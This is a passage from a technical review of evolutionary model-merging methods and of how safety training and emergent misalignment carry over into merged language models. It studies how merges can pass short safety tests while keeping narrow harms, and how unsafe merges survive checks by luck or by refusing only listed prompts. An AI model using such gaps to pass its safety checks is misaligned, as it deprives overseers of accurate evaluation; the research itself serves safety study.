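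Pugh and colleagues recommend using two descriptors at once, an aligned one to drive progress and another for the variety the user wants. To test whether a descriptor is aligned, they suggest running novelty search on it alone and checking whether that beats a search on fitness. A merged model's answer length and tone are probably more like the direction a robot faces than the place where it stops, so a user who wants merges in many styles may need a second descriptor tied to skill. This is an inference from work on robots, but the proposed test would also work on merges.

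### CycleQD and its rotating scores

One way to get aligned descriptors is to use task scores. Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct into three experts, for coding, operating-system commands and database queries. Their method keeps three grids. In the coding grid, the coding score is the fitness, and the operating-system and database scores are the descriptors. Each descriptor has 15 intervals, so the grid has 225 cells, with one model per cell. Each of the other two grids uses a different score as the fitness and the remaining two as descriptors.

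Each generation, the search picks parents from one of three grids in rotation, so each skill serves as the fitness measure for 400 of the 1,200 generations. Each new merged model competes for a place in all three grids.

To combine two parents, the software draws two random numbers, ω₁ and ω₂, and gives the parents' task vectors the weights ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂) and ω₂/(ω₁ + ω₂). The numbers can be negative. For example, if they are 1.5 and −0.5, the new merge gets 1.5 times the first parent's task vector minus half of the second's. Subtracting a task vector can remove a trait, as Ilharco and colleagues showed with toxic text, so a negative weight might also weaken a trait that a developer deliberately trained into a parent.

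Mixing alone can only produce combinations of the three experts' task vectors. To go beyond these, CycleQD mutates each merged model using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of weights as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. The mutation multiplies each strength by a random factor, which changes the emphasis among existing patterns without adding new noise.

At the end, the software merges the best model from each grid into one. The scores below are for this merged model, which was never in the archive.

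| Model | Coding | Database | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| Coding expert | 70.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Database expert | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Operating-system expert | 66.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Plain average of the experts | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| Merge tuned by CMA-ES | 69.3 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| Merge tuned by NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
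| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

CycleQD has the highest average, but it leads NSGA-II by only 0.8 points and scores below the database expert on the database task. The archive may not be the cause of the lead, because the rival merging methods had no mutation step and mutation made a large difference within CycleQD. With fixed roles and no mutation, the average was 47.6. Rotating the roles raised it to 49.4, adding mutation raised it to 51.7, and favouring strong parents raised it to 52.4. Replacing CycleQD's special mutation with ordinary random noise gave 48.5, which is lower than the 49.4 reached without mutation.

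This search used mathematics as neither a fitness score nor a descriptor, so no cell in any of the grids would have shown a decline in mathematical ability. The final model's GSM8K score was 88% of the original Llama model's. The merge probably inherited this decline, because the three experts' scores had already fallen to between 82% and 93% of the original's.

### Sharing a limited reward

Abrantes and colleagues avoid hand-picked descriptors altogether. Their method, M2N2, makes the models in the archive share a fixed reward for each question. The fitness of a model θ is

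fitness(θ) = Σⱼ cⱼ × s(xⱼ | θ) / (zⱼ + ε).

Here s(xⱼ | θ) is the model's score on question j, and zⱼ is the total score of all models in the archive on that question. The capacity cⱼ is the total reward available, which is 1 for a question marked right or wrong, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In an archive of 15 models, each model earns 1/15 of a point for a question that all 15 answer correctly, while a model earns a full point for a question that only it answers correctly. A merge that is the only model to solve two questions therefore outranks one that solves 29 questions that every other model also solves. A new merge enters the archive if it outperforms the worst model there.

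The team first tested M2N2 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by evolving small image classifiers with 19,210 weights from random starting values. The plain genetic algorithm kept the 20 best models without sharing. MAP-Elites used a 10 × 10 grid whose descriptors were accuracy on odd digits and on even digits. Over ten runs of each method, M2N2 reached the highest test accuracy of those that merge models, by a substantial margin.

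The version of the genetic algorithm that merged models was ahead of the version that only mutated them until about step 12,000, but it then settled on a worse solution. Each merge made the models in the population more alike, and nothing restored the variety that further merging needed. Gradually weakening the competition in M2N2 also made it settle earlier and on worse solutions.

MAP-Elites had the opposite problem. Its descriptors were accuracy scores, so the grid reserved cells for models that were bad at odd digits, even digits or both. Variety kept rising throughout the run as these cells filled, but the share of digits that at least one model could recognise stayed lower than with M2N2. So descriptors that align with overall accuracy, as accuracy on half of the digits clearly does, aren't enough to keep poor models out of the grid.

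The same ranking appeared when the team merged a mathematics model with a model trained to use a shopping website. Averaged over the two tasks and three runs, M2N2 scored 63.5, MAP-Elites 60.1, the genetic algorithm 60.1 and CMA-ES 49.1. MAP-Elites' score varied by about 2 points between runs, so the gap suggests but does not establish that it performs worse than M2N2.

CycleQD also uses scores as descriptors, but it limits the damage by selecting parents more often if they do well on all three tasks and by starting its grids at 85% of the weakest expert's score instead of at zero. The higher starting point may not help on the database task, though. The operating-system expert scored 0.0 on the final database test, and if it also scored zero during the search, the database scale started at zero anyway.

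### AC/DC and tasks that nobody wrote

AC/DC, the system in which Dai and colleagues evolve merges and tasks together, replaces the grid with skill vectors, which are much more detailed. Each merge's vector has a 1 for every task the merge passes and a 0 for every task it fails. Two merges with the same average score can have very different vectors. Dai and colleagues point out that CycleQD's broad scores could not distinguish a physics specialist from a biology specialist if both scored in the same interval for "science".

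The search chooses which merges to keep using a form of dominated novelty search, which compares each merge only with merges that perform better. For each comparison, the software calculates the share of tasks that the weaker merge passes and the stronger one fails, giving more weight to tasks that most models fail. The weaker merge's novelty score is the average of its three lowest shares. Suppose that, of five equally weighted tasks, merge A passes tasks 1 to 4, merge B passes tasks 1 to 3, and merge C passes only task 5. A passes every task that B passes, so B's novelty score is 0. C passes one task that both A and B fail, so its novelty score is 20%. An archive with room for two merges would keep A and C, although B passes three times as many tasks as C.

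A large language model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes the tasks, starting from a few that people supplied. Each task comes with a program that scores the answers. Every five generations, Qwen writes harder versions of tasks that most merges pass, easier versions of tasks that most fail, and some new variants. It tries to solve its own tasks and corrects errors, and a judge model rejects tasks that are too similar to earlier ones. If no merge can pass a task, the system restores the version it came from. A run lasts 50 generations, with 16 merges and up to 250 tasks in use at any time, and produces about 1,000 accepted tasks.

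So no person directly chose the properties that distinguish one merge from another, though the starting tasks still have some influence. When Dai and colleagues left out a starting task about code, an eight-model group's Coverage (the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly) fell from 93.3% to 90.2% on a coding benchmark but rose from 67.8% to 73.3% on general knowledge. The comparison rests on two runs with the coding task and apparently one without it, so some of the difference may be chance.

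Evolving the tasks also seems to help. Coverage for eight models was 67.9% with evolved tasks and 64.3% with the original ones. But the 64.3% comes from the fifth generation of a normal run, before the tasks had changed, so it also reflects a much shorter search.

Three expert reviewers judged 97.8% of a sample of 47 tasks to be correct. At that rate, about five or six of 250 tasks would be faulty. A few bad tasks hardly affect an average, but they could have a large effect on a search that rewards rare successes. If a task has a wrong answer key and only one merge gives that wrong answer, AC/DC credits the merge with a skill that no rival has. M2N2 would give it the full reward for the question, as much as it could get from 15 questions that all 15 models solve. The same would happen if only one merge found a loophole in the scoring. Neither paper reports such a case, but the risk follows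 from the formulas. It suggests that people should first check the tasks that only one model passes.

### What the gibberish filter adds

A merge also has to meet a minimal criterion before it can enter AC/DC's archive. The system picks three of the merge's answers at random, and a judge model checks that they are coherent. Dai and colleagues explain that a broken model might otherwise match the right answer by accident and spread through the population. They take the idea from Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley, who showed in 2017 that simple pass-or-fail conditions can keep out useless candidates without directing the search.

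The team measured how much each component contributed by removing it. The table gives Coverage averaged across seven benchmarks for models based on Qwen 2.

| Version | 3 models | 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Full AC/DC | 60.82 | 69.00 |
| Selection on fitness alone | 58.36 | 67.82 |
| No gibberish filter | 58.43 | 68.12 |
| No mutation | 59.66 | 67.81 |
| No check that tasks are new | 60.32 | 68.63 |
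| All of these removed | 58.46 | 61.98 |

By these figures, removing the filter lowered performance by 2.39 points with three models and 0.88 with eight, while selecting on fitness alone lowered it by 2.46 and 1.18. The paper's discussion swaps the two pairs of numbers, but the difference is too small to matter here. Either way, a crude coherence check helped a group of three models about as much as the whole mechanism for preserving variety.

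A minimal criterion can improve the measured score as well as protect against something the score misses. It probably helped here because incoherent models are also bad at answering questions, but unsafe models are not necessarily less accurate.

The filter is also easy to pass. If a merge produces gibberish in 20% of its answers, three random answers will all look fine 51% of the time (0.8³). The filter can catch thoroughly broken merges, but it will often miss the occasional degeneration that Qing and colleagues found in high-scoring merges.

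In the same tests, AC/DC also beat CycleQD, whose eight-model group had a Coverage of 65.42. But the two searches differed in more than their archives. CycleQD selected models using 200 fixed questions, while AC/DC used a 72-billion-parameter model to write new tasks throughout the search.

### Weak models as ancestors

Archives keep weak merges because their descendants may be strong. In one AC/DC run on Qwen 2 models, two parents that scored 0.528 and 0.488 produced a merge that scored only 0.476, but that merge became an ancestor of one of the eight models in the final group. Dai and colleagues present this as an advantage of evolutionary search. The same kind of detour helped novelty search get through the mazes.

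A harmful trait can spread the same way. Suppose a merge solves a few rare tasks but also gives dangerous advice. The search keeps it in the archive for solving those tasks, and its children inherit part of its task vector, including whatever produces the advice. If every merge mixes two parents equally and the other parents are unrelated, a great-grandchild still has an eighth of the original task vector. That may be too little to matter, but selection can raise the share if the useful skill and the harmful trait come from the same weights.

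Favouring strong parents, as CycleQD does, makes low-scoring merges less likely to pass on faults, but it doesn't address merges that score well and behave badly in ways that no task measures. Any ancestor can pass on a fault, so the recorded lineage has to include merges that the search later discarded.

### Lucky scores that hold a cell

In a grid, a merge keeps its cell until another merge scores higher, so an overestimate can last for the whole run. Suppose a merge with a true accuracy of 60% gets 72 of 100 questions right by luck and takes a cell. A merge with a true accuracy of 66% then competes for the cell on another 100 questions. To replace the worse merge, it has to get at least 73 right, which happens only about 8% of the time.

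Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, examined this problem in simulated robots whose results vary from one trial to the next. They let each method build an archive, retested every stored solution 512 times, and rebuilt the archive from the median results. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the uncorrected version an "illusory" archive and finds that it can differ substantially from the corrected one. In one of Flageat and Cully's walking tasks, MAP-Elites ended up with a worse corrected archive than a version that only tried random solutions. MAP-Elites had repeatedly modified promising solutions, which meant testing many similar ones until some scored well by chance.

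Chance can also make a descriptor wrong. A merged model that gives unsafe answers to 10% of hostile prompts will give none in a test of 20 prompts about 12% of the time, and the search will then classify it as safe. Erratic candidates have an advantage, because their descriptors change from test to test and their offspring can land in several cells.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Drawback |
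|---|---|---|
| Fixed resampling | Tests every newcomer several times and averages the results | Costly, and seems to hamper exploration |
| Adaptive sampling | Retests an occupant whenever a newcomer challenges it | Slow, because tests must run in sequence |
| Archive sampling | Retests the whole archive every generation | A newcomer with one lucky test can still displace a well-tested occupant |
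| Parallel adaptive sampling | Also tests newcomers as often as the median occupant | Takes longer |
| Deep-Grid | Keeps several candidates per cell and lets any newcomer replace one of them | Struggles to settle on the very best candidates |

Fixed resampling, the obvious choice, did surprisingly badly, and at the smallest testing budget it did even worse than plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suggest that it required reliable results from the start and so rejected early, clumsy walkers whose descendants might have improved. Admitting uncertain candidates and retesting them later worked better.

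Deep-Grid, which Flageat and Cully had introduced in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), needs no repeated tests. It treats the similar candidates in a cell as rough evidence about one another. It was the best method on three of the four tasks, but on the hardest, a four-legged robot, the two methods that retest the whole archive were clearly better. According to *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), adaptive sampling adds another safeguard by deleting candidates whose descriptors too often fall outside their cell.

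For merged models, these remedies have to retest on new questions. A second trial of a robot brings new random conditions, but a language model set to give its most likely answer will usually repeat itself on the same questions. AC/DC already does something close to retesting on new questions, because it tests its stored merges on the new tasks every five generations, and a merge that was lucky on the old tasks can lose its place. CycleQD has up to 675 cells to retest, so retesting only the models that the search is about to use as parents would be more practical.

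### Safety as a descriptor, an objective or a criterion

A developer who measures safety during the search must also decide how to use the measurement. In the invented example below, the archive separates merges that give short answers from those that give long ones, and the developer wants to release a merge that gives unsafe answers at most 2% of the time.

| Merge | Accuracy | Unsafe answers | Length |
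|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | short |
| B | 62% | 5% | short |
| C | 70% | 20% | short |
| D | 48% | 2% | long |
| E | 58% | 4% | long |
| F | 66% | 15% | long |

If safety is a descriptor, the grid has four cells, one for each combination of safe or unsafe merges and short or long answers. If safety is part of the objective, the grid has only two cells, for short and long answers, and the score is accuracy minus two points for each percentage point of unsafe answers. If safety is a minimal criterion, the grid has the same two cells, but a merge with more than 2% unsafe answers can't enter.

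| Use of safety | Merges kept | Highest accuracy | Most unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | A, C, D, F | 70% | 20% |
| Objective | B, E | 62% | 5% |
| Minimal criterion | A, D | 50% | 2% |

The descriptor reserves places for unsafe models, and the search fills those places with the most accurate unsafe models, which here are also the most dangerous. It therefore keeps C and F instead of B and E, which are much closer to the limit. If the search then picks two different parents at random, only one of the six possible pairs consists of two safe merges. The developer does learn that, among merges with short answers, staying within the limit lowers accuracy by 20 points. That information is useful, but the developer has to store and guard C and F to get it.

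The objective provides no guarantee. B replaces A because its 12 extra points of accuracy outweigh its 4 extra points of unsafe answers. With a penalty of four points, the archive would keep A and E, and with six it would keep A and D. The outcome therefore depends on a penalty that the developer has to choose before seeing the trade-off.

Treating safety and accuracy as two separate objectives removes the penalty, but the search can still keep unsafe merges. If answer length is ignored, an algorithm such as NSGA-II would favour every merge here except D, because A beats D on both objectives and no merge beats any of the others on both. It would keep C, despite its 20% unsafe answers, because no other merge is as accurate. Guo and colleagues' EvoPref works this way, which helps explain why about a third of its stored adapters trade some safety for helpfulness.

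The minimal criterion keeps C and F out, but it also removes B and E, whose descendants might have become both safe and accurate. It doesn't favor safer merges among those under the limit, so a newcomer with 51% accuracy and 2% unsafe answers would replace A. It also depends heavily on how good the test is. If a merge may give at most two unsafe answers to 100 prompts, a merge with B's true rate of 5% passes about 12% of the time, and one with D's true rate of 2% fails about a third of the time. A search that tries 300 merges like B would let in about 35 of them. Retesting occupants on new prompts would remove most of these and make it harder for merges to survive by refusing only the prompts on a fixed list.

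A developer can also combine a loose criterion with a descriptor. If the archive rejects merges with more than 10% unsafe answers and puts those above and below 2% in separate cells, it keeps A, B, D and E and rejects C and F. The search can then breed from B and E. The developer applies the strict 2% limit when choosing a merge to release, ideally after a larger test than was practical during the search. However, the search can no longer reach a safe merge by way of a very unsafe one, and the developer must make sure that B and E are not released.

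## Traits that merged models inherit without being tested

A search can use safety as a descriptor, an objective or a minimal criterion only if somebody measures it during the run. Every merged model has untested traits, behaviours that neither the fitness function nor a descriptor measures. The search changes these too, because any change to a recipe alters how much of each parent ends up in the merge.

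### One unsafe parent

Early work on merging mostly left safety untested. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged safety-trained general chat models with much less safe specialist models. They sent the merged models 1,733 harmful requests and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to count the safe responses.

They ran two versions of Akiba and colleagues' evolutionary search. One scored candidates only on questions that the specialists had written and answered in their own fields. The other added safety data: an uncensored model wrote harmful questions, the parents answered them, and the team kept the refusals as reference answers. The score was then

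score = (fit to the refusals) + 0.3 × (fit to the specialists' answers),

where fit measures how well the merge predicts each token of a reference answer. The table shows the percentage of safe responses. SLERP is a merging method that averages two models along an arc instead of a straight line.

| Parents and their scores | Method | Search on specialist data | Search with safety data added |
|---|---|---|---|
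| Mistral 91.5, MAmmoTH 64.8 | TIES | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| | DARE with TIES | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| | SLERP | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3 97.9, OpenBioLLM 48.3 | TIES | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| | DARE with TIES | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| | SLERP | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Mistral 91.6, WizardMath 80.0, MAmmoTH 65.0 | TIES | 49.1 | 76.6 |
| | DARE with TIES | 48.3 | 81.1 |

In four of the eight rows, the search on specialist data produced a merge that was less safe than any of its parents. A merge's safety is therefore not just the average of its parents' safety. Hammoud and colleagues found the same in a public merge of seven models that people had downloaded more than 3,000 times. The parents responded safely to between 61.8% and 93.0% of requests, and the merge to 53.0%.

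Adding safety data raised the safety score by 17 points on average and rarely reduced accuracy, though the merges with Mistral were still much less safe than Mistral itself. The same data raised the score of a method without evolution by only 1.5 to 3 points. When the team weighted the two terms equally in the Llama merge, safe responses fell from 96.0% to 88.9% and accuracy did not improve.

The repair works only if at least one parent model refuses harmful requests, because the merged model gets its refusals from its parents. Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals used in the search and judged the final responses, so some of the gain may reflect that classifier's biases. Even so, the experiment showed that a merge search can lose safety when its score leaves safety out, and that including safety in the score can recover much of the loss.

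### Emergent misalignment

A general safety test can miss harm that is confined to one subject. This matters because fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, may also lead it to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, which nobody trained it to do. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in experiments on synthetic data, misalignment spread further to other fields when the original model had learned the task well. On harder tasks it stayed closer to the field of training, so some harmful parent models may show little general misbehaviour even before they are merged.

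In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied what merging does to such traits. They used public adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had deliberately trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. They measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and the narrow harm with versions of the same questions set in a hospital or a bank. A language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 62 of them agreed with it 90% of the time.

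The table shows how much broad misalignment survived as the partner's share of the merge grew. It reports retention, which is the rate of misaligned answers after merging divided by the rate before. If an adapter gives misaligned answers to 40% of questions and the merged model does so for 10%, retention is 25%.

| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
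|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% or less |

The misaligned partner had learned a different kind of bad advice but shared the broad misalignment, so the merge kept nearly all of that misalignment. An equal mix with a benign partner removed almost all of it, whereas simple averaging would suggest that half should remain. Raising the benign share from 30% to 40% cut the misalignment retained on Qwen from 37% to 10%. Two recipes that similar could easily get the same score in a search, although one is nearly four times as misaligned as the other.

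### The warning sign fades first

Merging with a benign adapter reduced the broad misalignment more than the narrow harm. When the benign adapter made up 40% of the Qwen merge, the merge kept 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow harm survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misalignment never did. Two other benign adapters, one for mathematics and one for retrieval, produced the same pattern on Llama.

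If the original adapter gave misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones (both rates are invented), then at the reported retention rates the merge would do so for 3% and 22%. A tester who asked the merge 20 general questions would have a 54% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. With 20 medical questions, the chance would be below 1%. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that a merge can look safer than it is, because the misaligned answers to general questions that would have prompted a closer look disappear first.

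The narrow harm and the broad misalignment seem to differ in how redundantly the weights store them. When the researchers kept a random 60% of an adapter's weight changes, without merging it with a partner, between a fifth and a third of the narrow harm remained, but at most about a tenth of the broad misalignment did. This doesn't explain why training stores the two traits differently.

The merging method also affects how much of each harm remains. With a benign share of 20% on Qwen, plain averaging kept 55% of the broad misalignment and 70% of the narrow harm, whereas TIES kept 26% and 50%. TIES, which many evolutionary searches use, therefore removes more of both harms, but it leaves less broad misalignment, the warning sign, relative to the narrow harm that remains.

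A search could make this worse if it used a general safety test as its minimal criterion. If the medical adapter also carried medical knowledge that raised the score, the search would favour recipes with just enough of the benign partner to pass the test. In those recipes, the narrow harm remains even though the test no longer detects a problem. Zhou and Rodolà chose their mixing weights by hand, so nobody has yet seen a search do this.

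Dilution can also remove harms. In most tests, the researchers rescaled the partner so that its weight changes were as large as the harmful adapter's. When they instead merged a strongly aligned retrieval adapter at its natural size, a 10% share removed both harms.

### Three parents, two generations

Many searches merge merges, so a trait can fade in one generation and return in a later one. Take three adapters for Qwen2.5-14B: the medical one, the financial one and a benign one. In the first generation, a search mixes 60% of the medical adapter with 40% of the benign one. In the second, it mixes the result equally with the financial adapter:

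0.5 × (0.6 × medical + 0.4 × benign) + 0.5 × financial = 0.3 × medical + 0.2 × benign + 0.5 × financial

The benign share has fallen to 20%. At that share, the medical adapter alone kept 62% of its broad misalignment. Mixing the medical and financial adapters in roughly these proportions kept 96% of their broad misalignment. If the two effects multiply, the second merge would keep about 60% of the broad misalignment.

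| Model | Broad misalignment retained | Bad medical advice retained | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical adapter | 100% | 100% | starting point |
| First generation | 10% | 37% | measured |
| Second generation | about 60% | unknown | extrapolated |

Zhou and Rodolà merged only two adapters at a time and never merged the result again, so the whole second generation is extrapolated. The estimate assumes that nothing rescales the weights between generations and that two misaligned adapters together fade at the same rate as the medical one alone. The financial adapter faded more slowly in their tests, so the true figure could be higher. The extrapolation doesn't cover the medical advice, because they did not report how much of it survives when the other adapter is also misaligned.

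Anyone who tested the financial adapter would find it misaligned, but the first-generation merge could pass a short general test and then serve as a parent, as merges do in EvoGM. If the second partner were another benign adapter instead, the medical share would fall to 30%, and both harms were already too rare to measure at 50%. Whether the trait returns therefore depends on which model the search picks next.

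### When safety training is the trait that fades

Safety training is a trait that only some parent models have, so merging can dilute it in the same way. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* includes a test of this in two model families, mixing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which had gone through safety training, in steps of 10%. The scores below are from ToxiGen, a test of how models handle hateful text, and higher scores are safer.

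| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Mixing in the first 10% of base weights removed about two thirds of Gemma's advantage over its base model and all of Qwen's. Scores on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, moved by only a few points across the whole range of mixes.

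Whether an unmeasured trait survives merging can depend on which benchmark the developer chooses. Gemma's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro peaked at 44.3% when the instruction-tuned share was 40%, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. A search on that test would have picked a merge whose ToxiGen score was no better than the base model's. But on the BBH reasoning tasks, the unmerged instruction-tuned model was the most accurate, so a search on BBH would have kept the safety training.

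The ToxiGen figures may overstate the loss. The ToxiGen task in the team's evaluation software normally asks a model to label statements as hateful or not. Gemma's score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 over half the range, which is what a model would get by giving every statement the same label. The drop could therefore mean that the merges had lost the ability to do the task, rather than that they had begun to write hateful text. The team also argues that no merge is less safe than its publicly available base model. In the team's own figures, Qwen's merges scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base, though differences that small could be chance.

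Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) reported a milder result in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They made 120 merges by adding either a mathematics adapter or an uncensored model's task vector to each of three chat models, using four merging methods and five mixing weights. They sent each merge 400 harmful requests and counted a response as a failure only if two classifiers both labeled it harmful.

| Chat model | Failures before merging | With mathematics | With the uncensored model |
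|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

Adding mathematics did not harm the two models with strong safety training. The apparent improvement came mostly from a scoring error on requests about copyrighted text. Mistral, whose safety training was weaker, got worse with either addition. A broad set of ordinary, harmless instructions also raised Qwen's failures from 20% to 28%. These figures cover only plain requests, and Ma and colleagues stress that a model that refuses those may still comply under a deliberate attack.

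The results probably differ because the merges differ. Ma and colleagues kept the chat model at full strength and added a skill to it, and their mathematics adapter had been trained on that same model. Mixing in a base model instead replaces part of the safety training. In Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, each specialist's task vector was the difference between the specialist and the chat model. If the specialist never had the chat model's safety training, adding that vector also subtracts some of the training. This explanation fits all three studies, but none of them tested it.

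Using a single task vector may also explain why Ma and colleagues found that the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points, even though TIES made a large difference in Zhou and Rodolà's results. TIES mainly resolves conflicts between parents, and a single task vector has nothing to conflict with.

### Abilities that survive without being scored

Merged models can keep traits that the search never tested. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators using M2N2, a method in which models share a limited reward for each question. One generator had learned from Japanese captions and the other three mainly from English ones. The search scored candidates only on images made from Japanese captions, yet the final merged model also understood English.

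To measure how similarly the models handle Japanese and English, the team took 100 Japanese captions with English translations, generated an image from each version, and scored how closely the two images matched in content, with 1 being a perfect match. The merge averaged 0.79, the Japanese parent 0.70, and the English parents between 0.57 and 0.58. The test shows that the merge treats the two languages alike, but it doesn't measure image quality. Three of the four parents understood English, so the result fits the finding that merging preserves what parents share.

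Abrantes and colleagues present this as evidence that merging avoids catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old abilities when a model learns new ones. But their own merge of two language models lost nearly half of one parent's skill in mathematics. That parent solved 74% of GSM8K problems, the shopping parent solved only 6%, and the merged model solved 40%. This happened even though mathematics was one of the two abilities scored during the search.

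A related dispute concerns evolution strategies, the noise-based search that Qiu and colleagues tested for reward hacking. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small Qwen model on 200 examples of an arithmetic puzzle and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense. The puzzle score stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

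They attribute this to the size of the weight changes. After 500 rounds, evolution had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Qiu and colleagues had found less drift with evolution than with GRPO, but they measured it in the models' outputs, which can stay similar even when the weights move a long way.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that only a small share of the changes, the larger ones, produced the improvement on the trained task. Other abilities largely survived when they trained with suitable settings, and they attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. This explanation is plausible, since 200 examples are very few, but it also means that forgetting is a risk when searches use few examples to save compute.

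Most merge searches change a handful of mixing weights and cannot move a model in arbitrary directions, so the forgetting result doesn't apply to them directly. The timing probably does carry over, since a search that keeps running after its score levels off can keep altering abilities that nobody scores.

### Abilities that no parent had

Even after testing every parent, an overseer might worry that a merge could do something none of them can. In the Japanese mathematics model, the search strengthened an ability that one parent already had. That parent, Abel, already solved 30% of the Japanese problems, though Song and Zheng credit the merged model with an ability that neither kind of parent had.

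Zhou and Rodolà tested a clearer case with activation oracles, which are adapters trained to read another model's internal signals and answer questions about them. One parent oracle had learned to classify these signals, and the other to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together. The researchers asked each oracle to find a secret word that a model had been trained to conceal, a task none of them had practised. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, while neither parent succeeded more than 9.5% of the time. Every merge of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%.

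The gap arises because mixing alone, as with CycleQD, can reach only combinations of the parents' task vectors. The best combination accounted for 37% of the joint oracle's weight changes, measured by their squared size. Letting the mixing weights differ from one part of the model to another raised this to 40%. As the researchers added more of the missing part to the best combination, more of the ability returned, although the missing part alone scored zero. A better search over mixing weights would therefore not have helped. The same limit might prevent mixing from producing some dangerous joint abilities, but evidence from one ability is not enough to rely on that.

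MERGEvolve can leave this restricted space because it adds random noise to the weights after merging the parents. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, applied it to ten adapters for a small Gemma model. They counted how many questions the final model solved out of those that all ten parents had failed.

| Benchmark | Form of answer | Solved by the final model | Expected from guessing |
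|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | four options | 13.95% | 25% |
| MMLU | four options | 9.46% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | up to ten options | 7.81% | about 10% |
| DROP | free answer | 6.32% | near zero |
| MATH | free answer | 2.26% | near zero |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method creates abilities absent from all the parents. The three multiple-choice results do not support this, since random guessing would have done better. A model that usually repeats its parents' mistakes would be expected to score below chance. Suppose all ten parents choose the same wrong option on an ARC-C question. A model that abandons that option 42% of the time, and then picks at random among the other three, will be right 14% of the time without any new ability.

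The comparison with guessing assumes that the models always chose an option, which they may not have. Wang and colleagues don't explain how their software read the answers, but two of the rival methods scored 13.6% and 19.5% on the full MMLU test, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that some outputs didn't contain a recognisable choice. Some of the "new" successes might then be questions that a parent model could already answer, but not in the right format.

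The free-answer results are stronger evidence, because a model rarely guesses a number or phrase correctly, but they involve few questions. The best single parent solved 14.3% of 1,000 MATH questions, so all ten parents failed at most 857, and 2.26% of those is at most 19 questions. The same reasoning gives at most 44 for DROP. DROP accepts only an exact match, so a change in wording can turn a failure into a success there too.

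Even these figures would be easier to interpret with another control. A resampled parent, like the one in the AC/DC tests, or an eleventh adapter of similar quality would probably also have solved a few of the failed questions, so only successes beyond that number would point to something new. The team also didn't test a version that merged the parents without adding noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether leaving the parents' space contributed anything. MERGEvolve may well have created some new ability, but these figures don't establish it.

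### Searched and hand-chosen recipes

All these traits could also go untested when a person chooses how to combine the models. To show that the search itself adds risk, a study would have to compare the safety of models merged by search with that of models merged by hand from the same parent models, and no such study seems to exist.

Hammoud and colleagues ran both evolutionary searches and a grid search, which tried every combination of a few preset values and kept the merge with the highest accuracy in the specialist field. Neither the grid search nor the evolutionary search on specialist data took safety into account. The evolved merge was less safe than the grid-search merge in seven of eight settings, and across all eight it gave safe responses 12 percentage points less often on average. When three models were merged, the gap was about 25 points.

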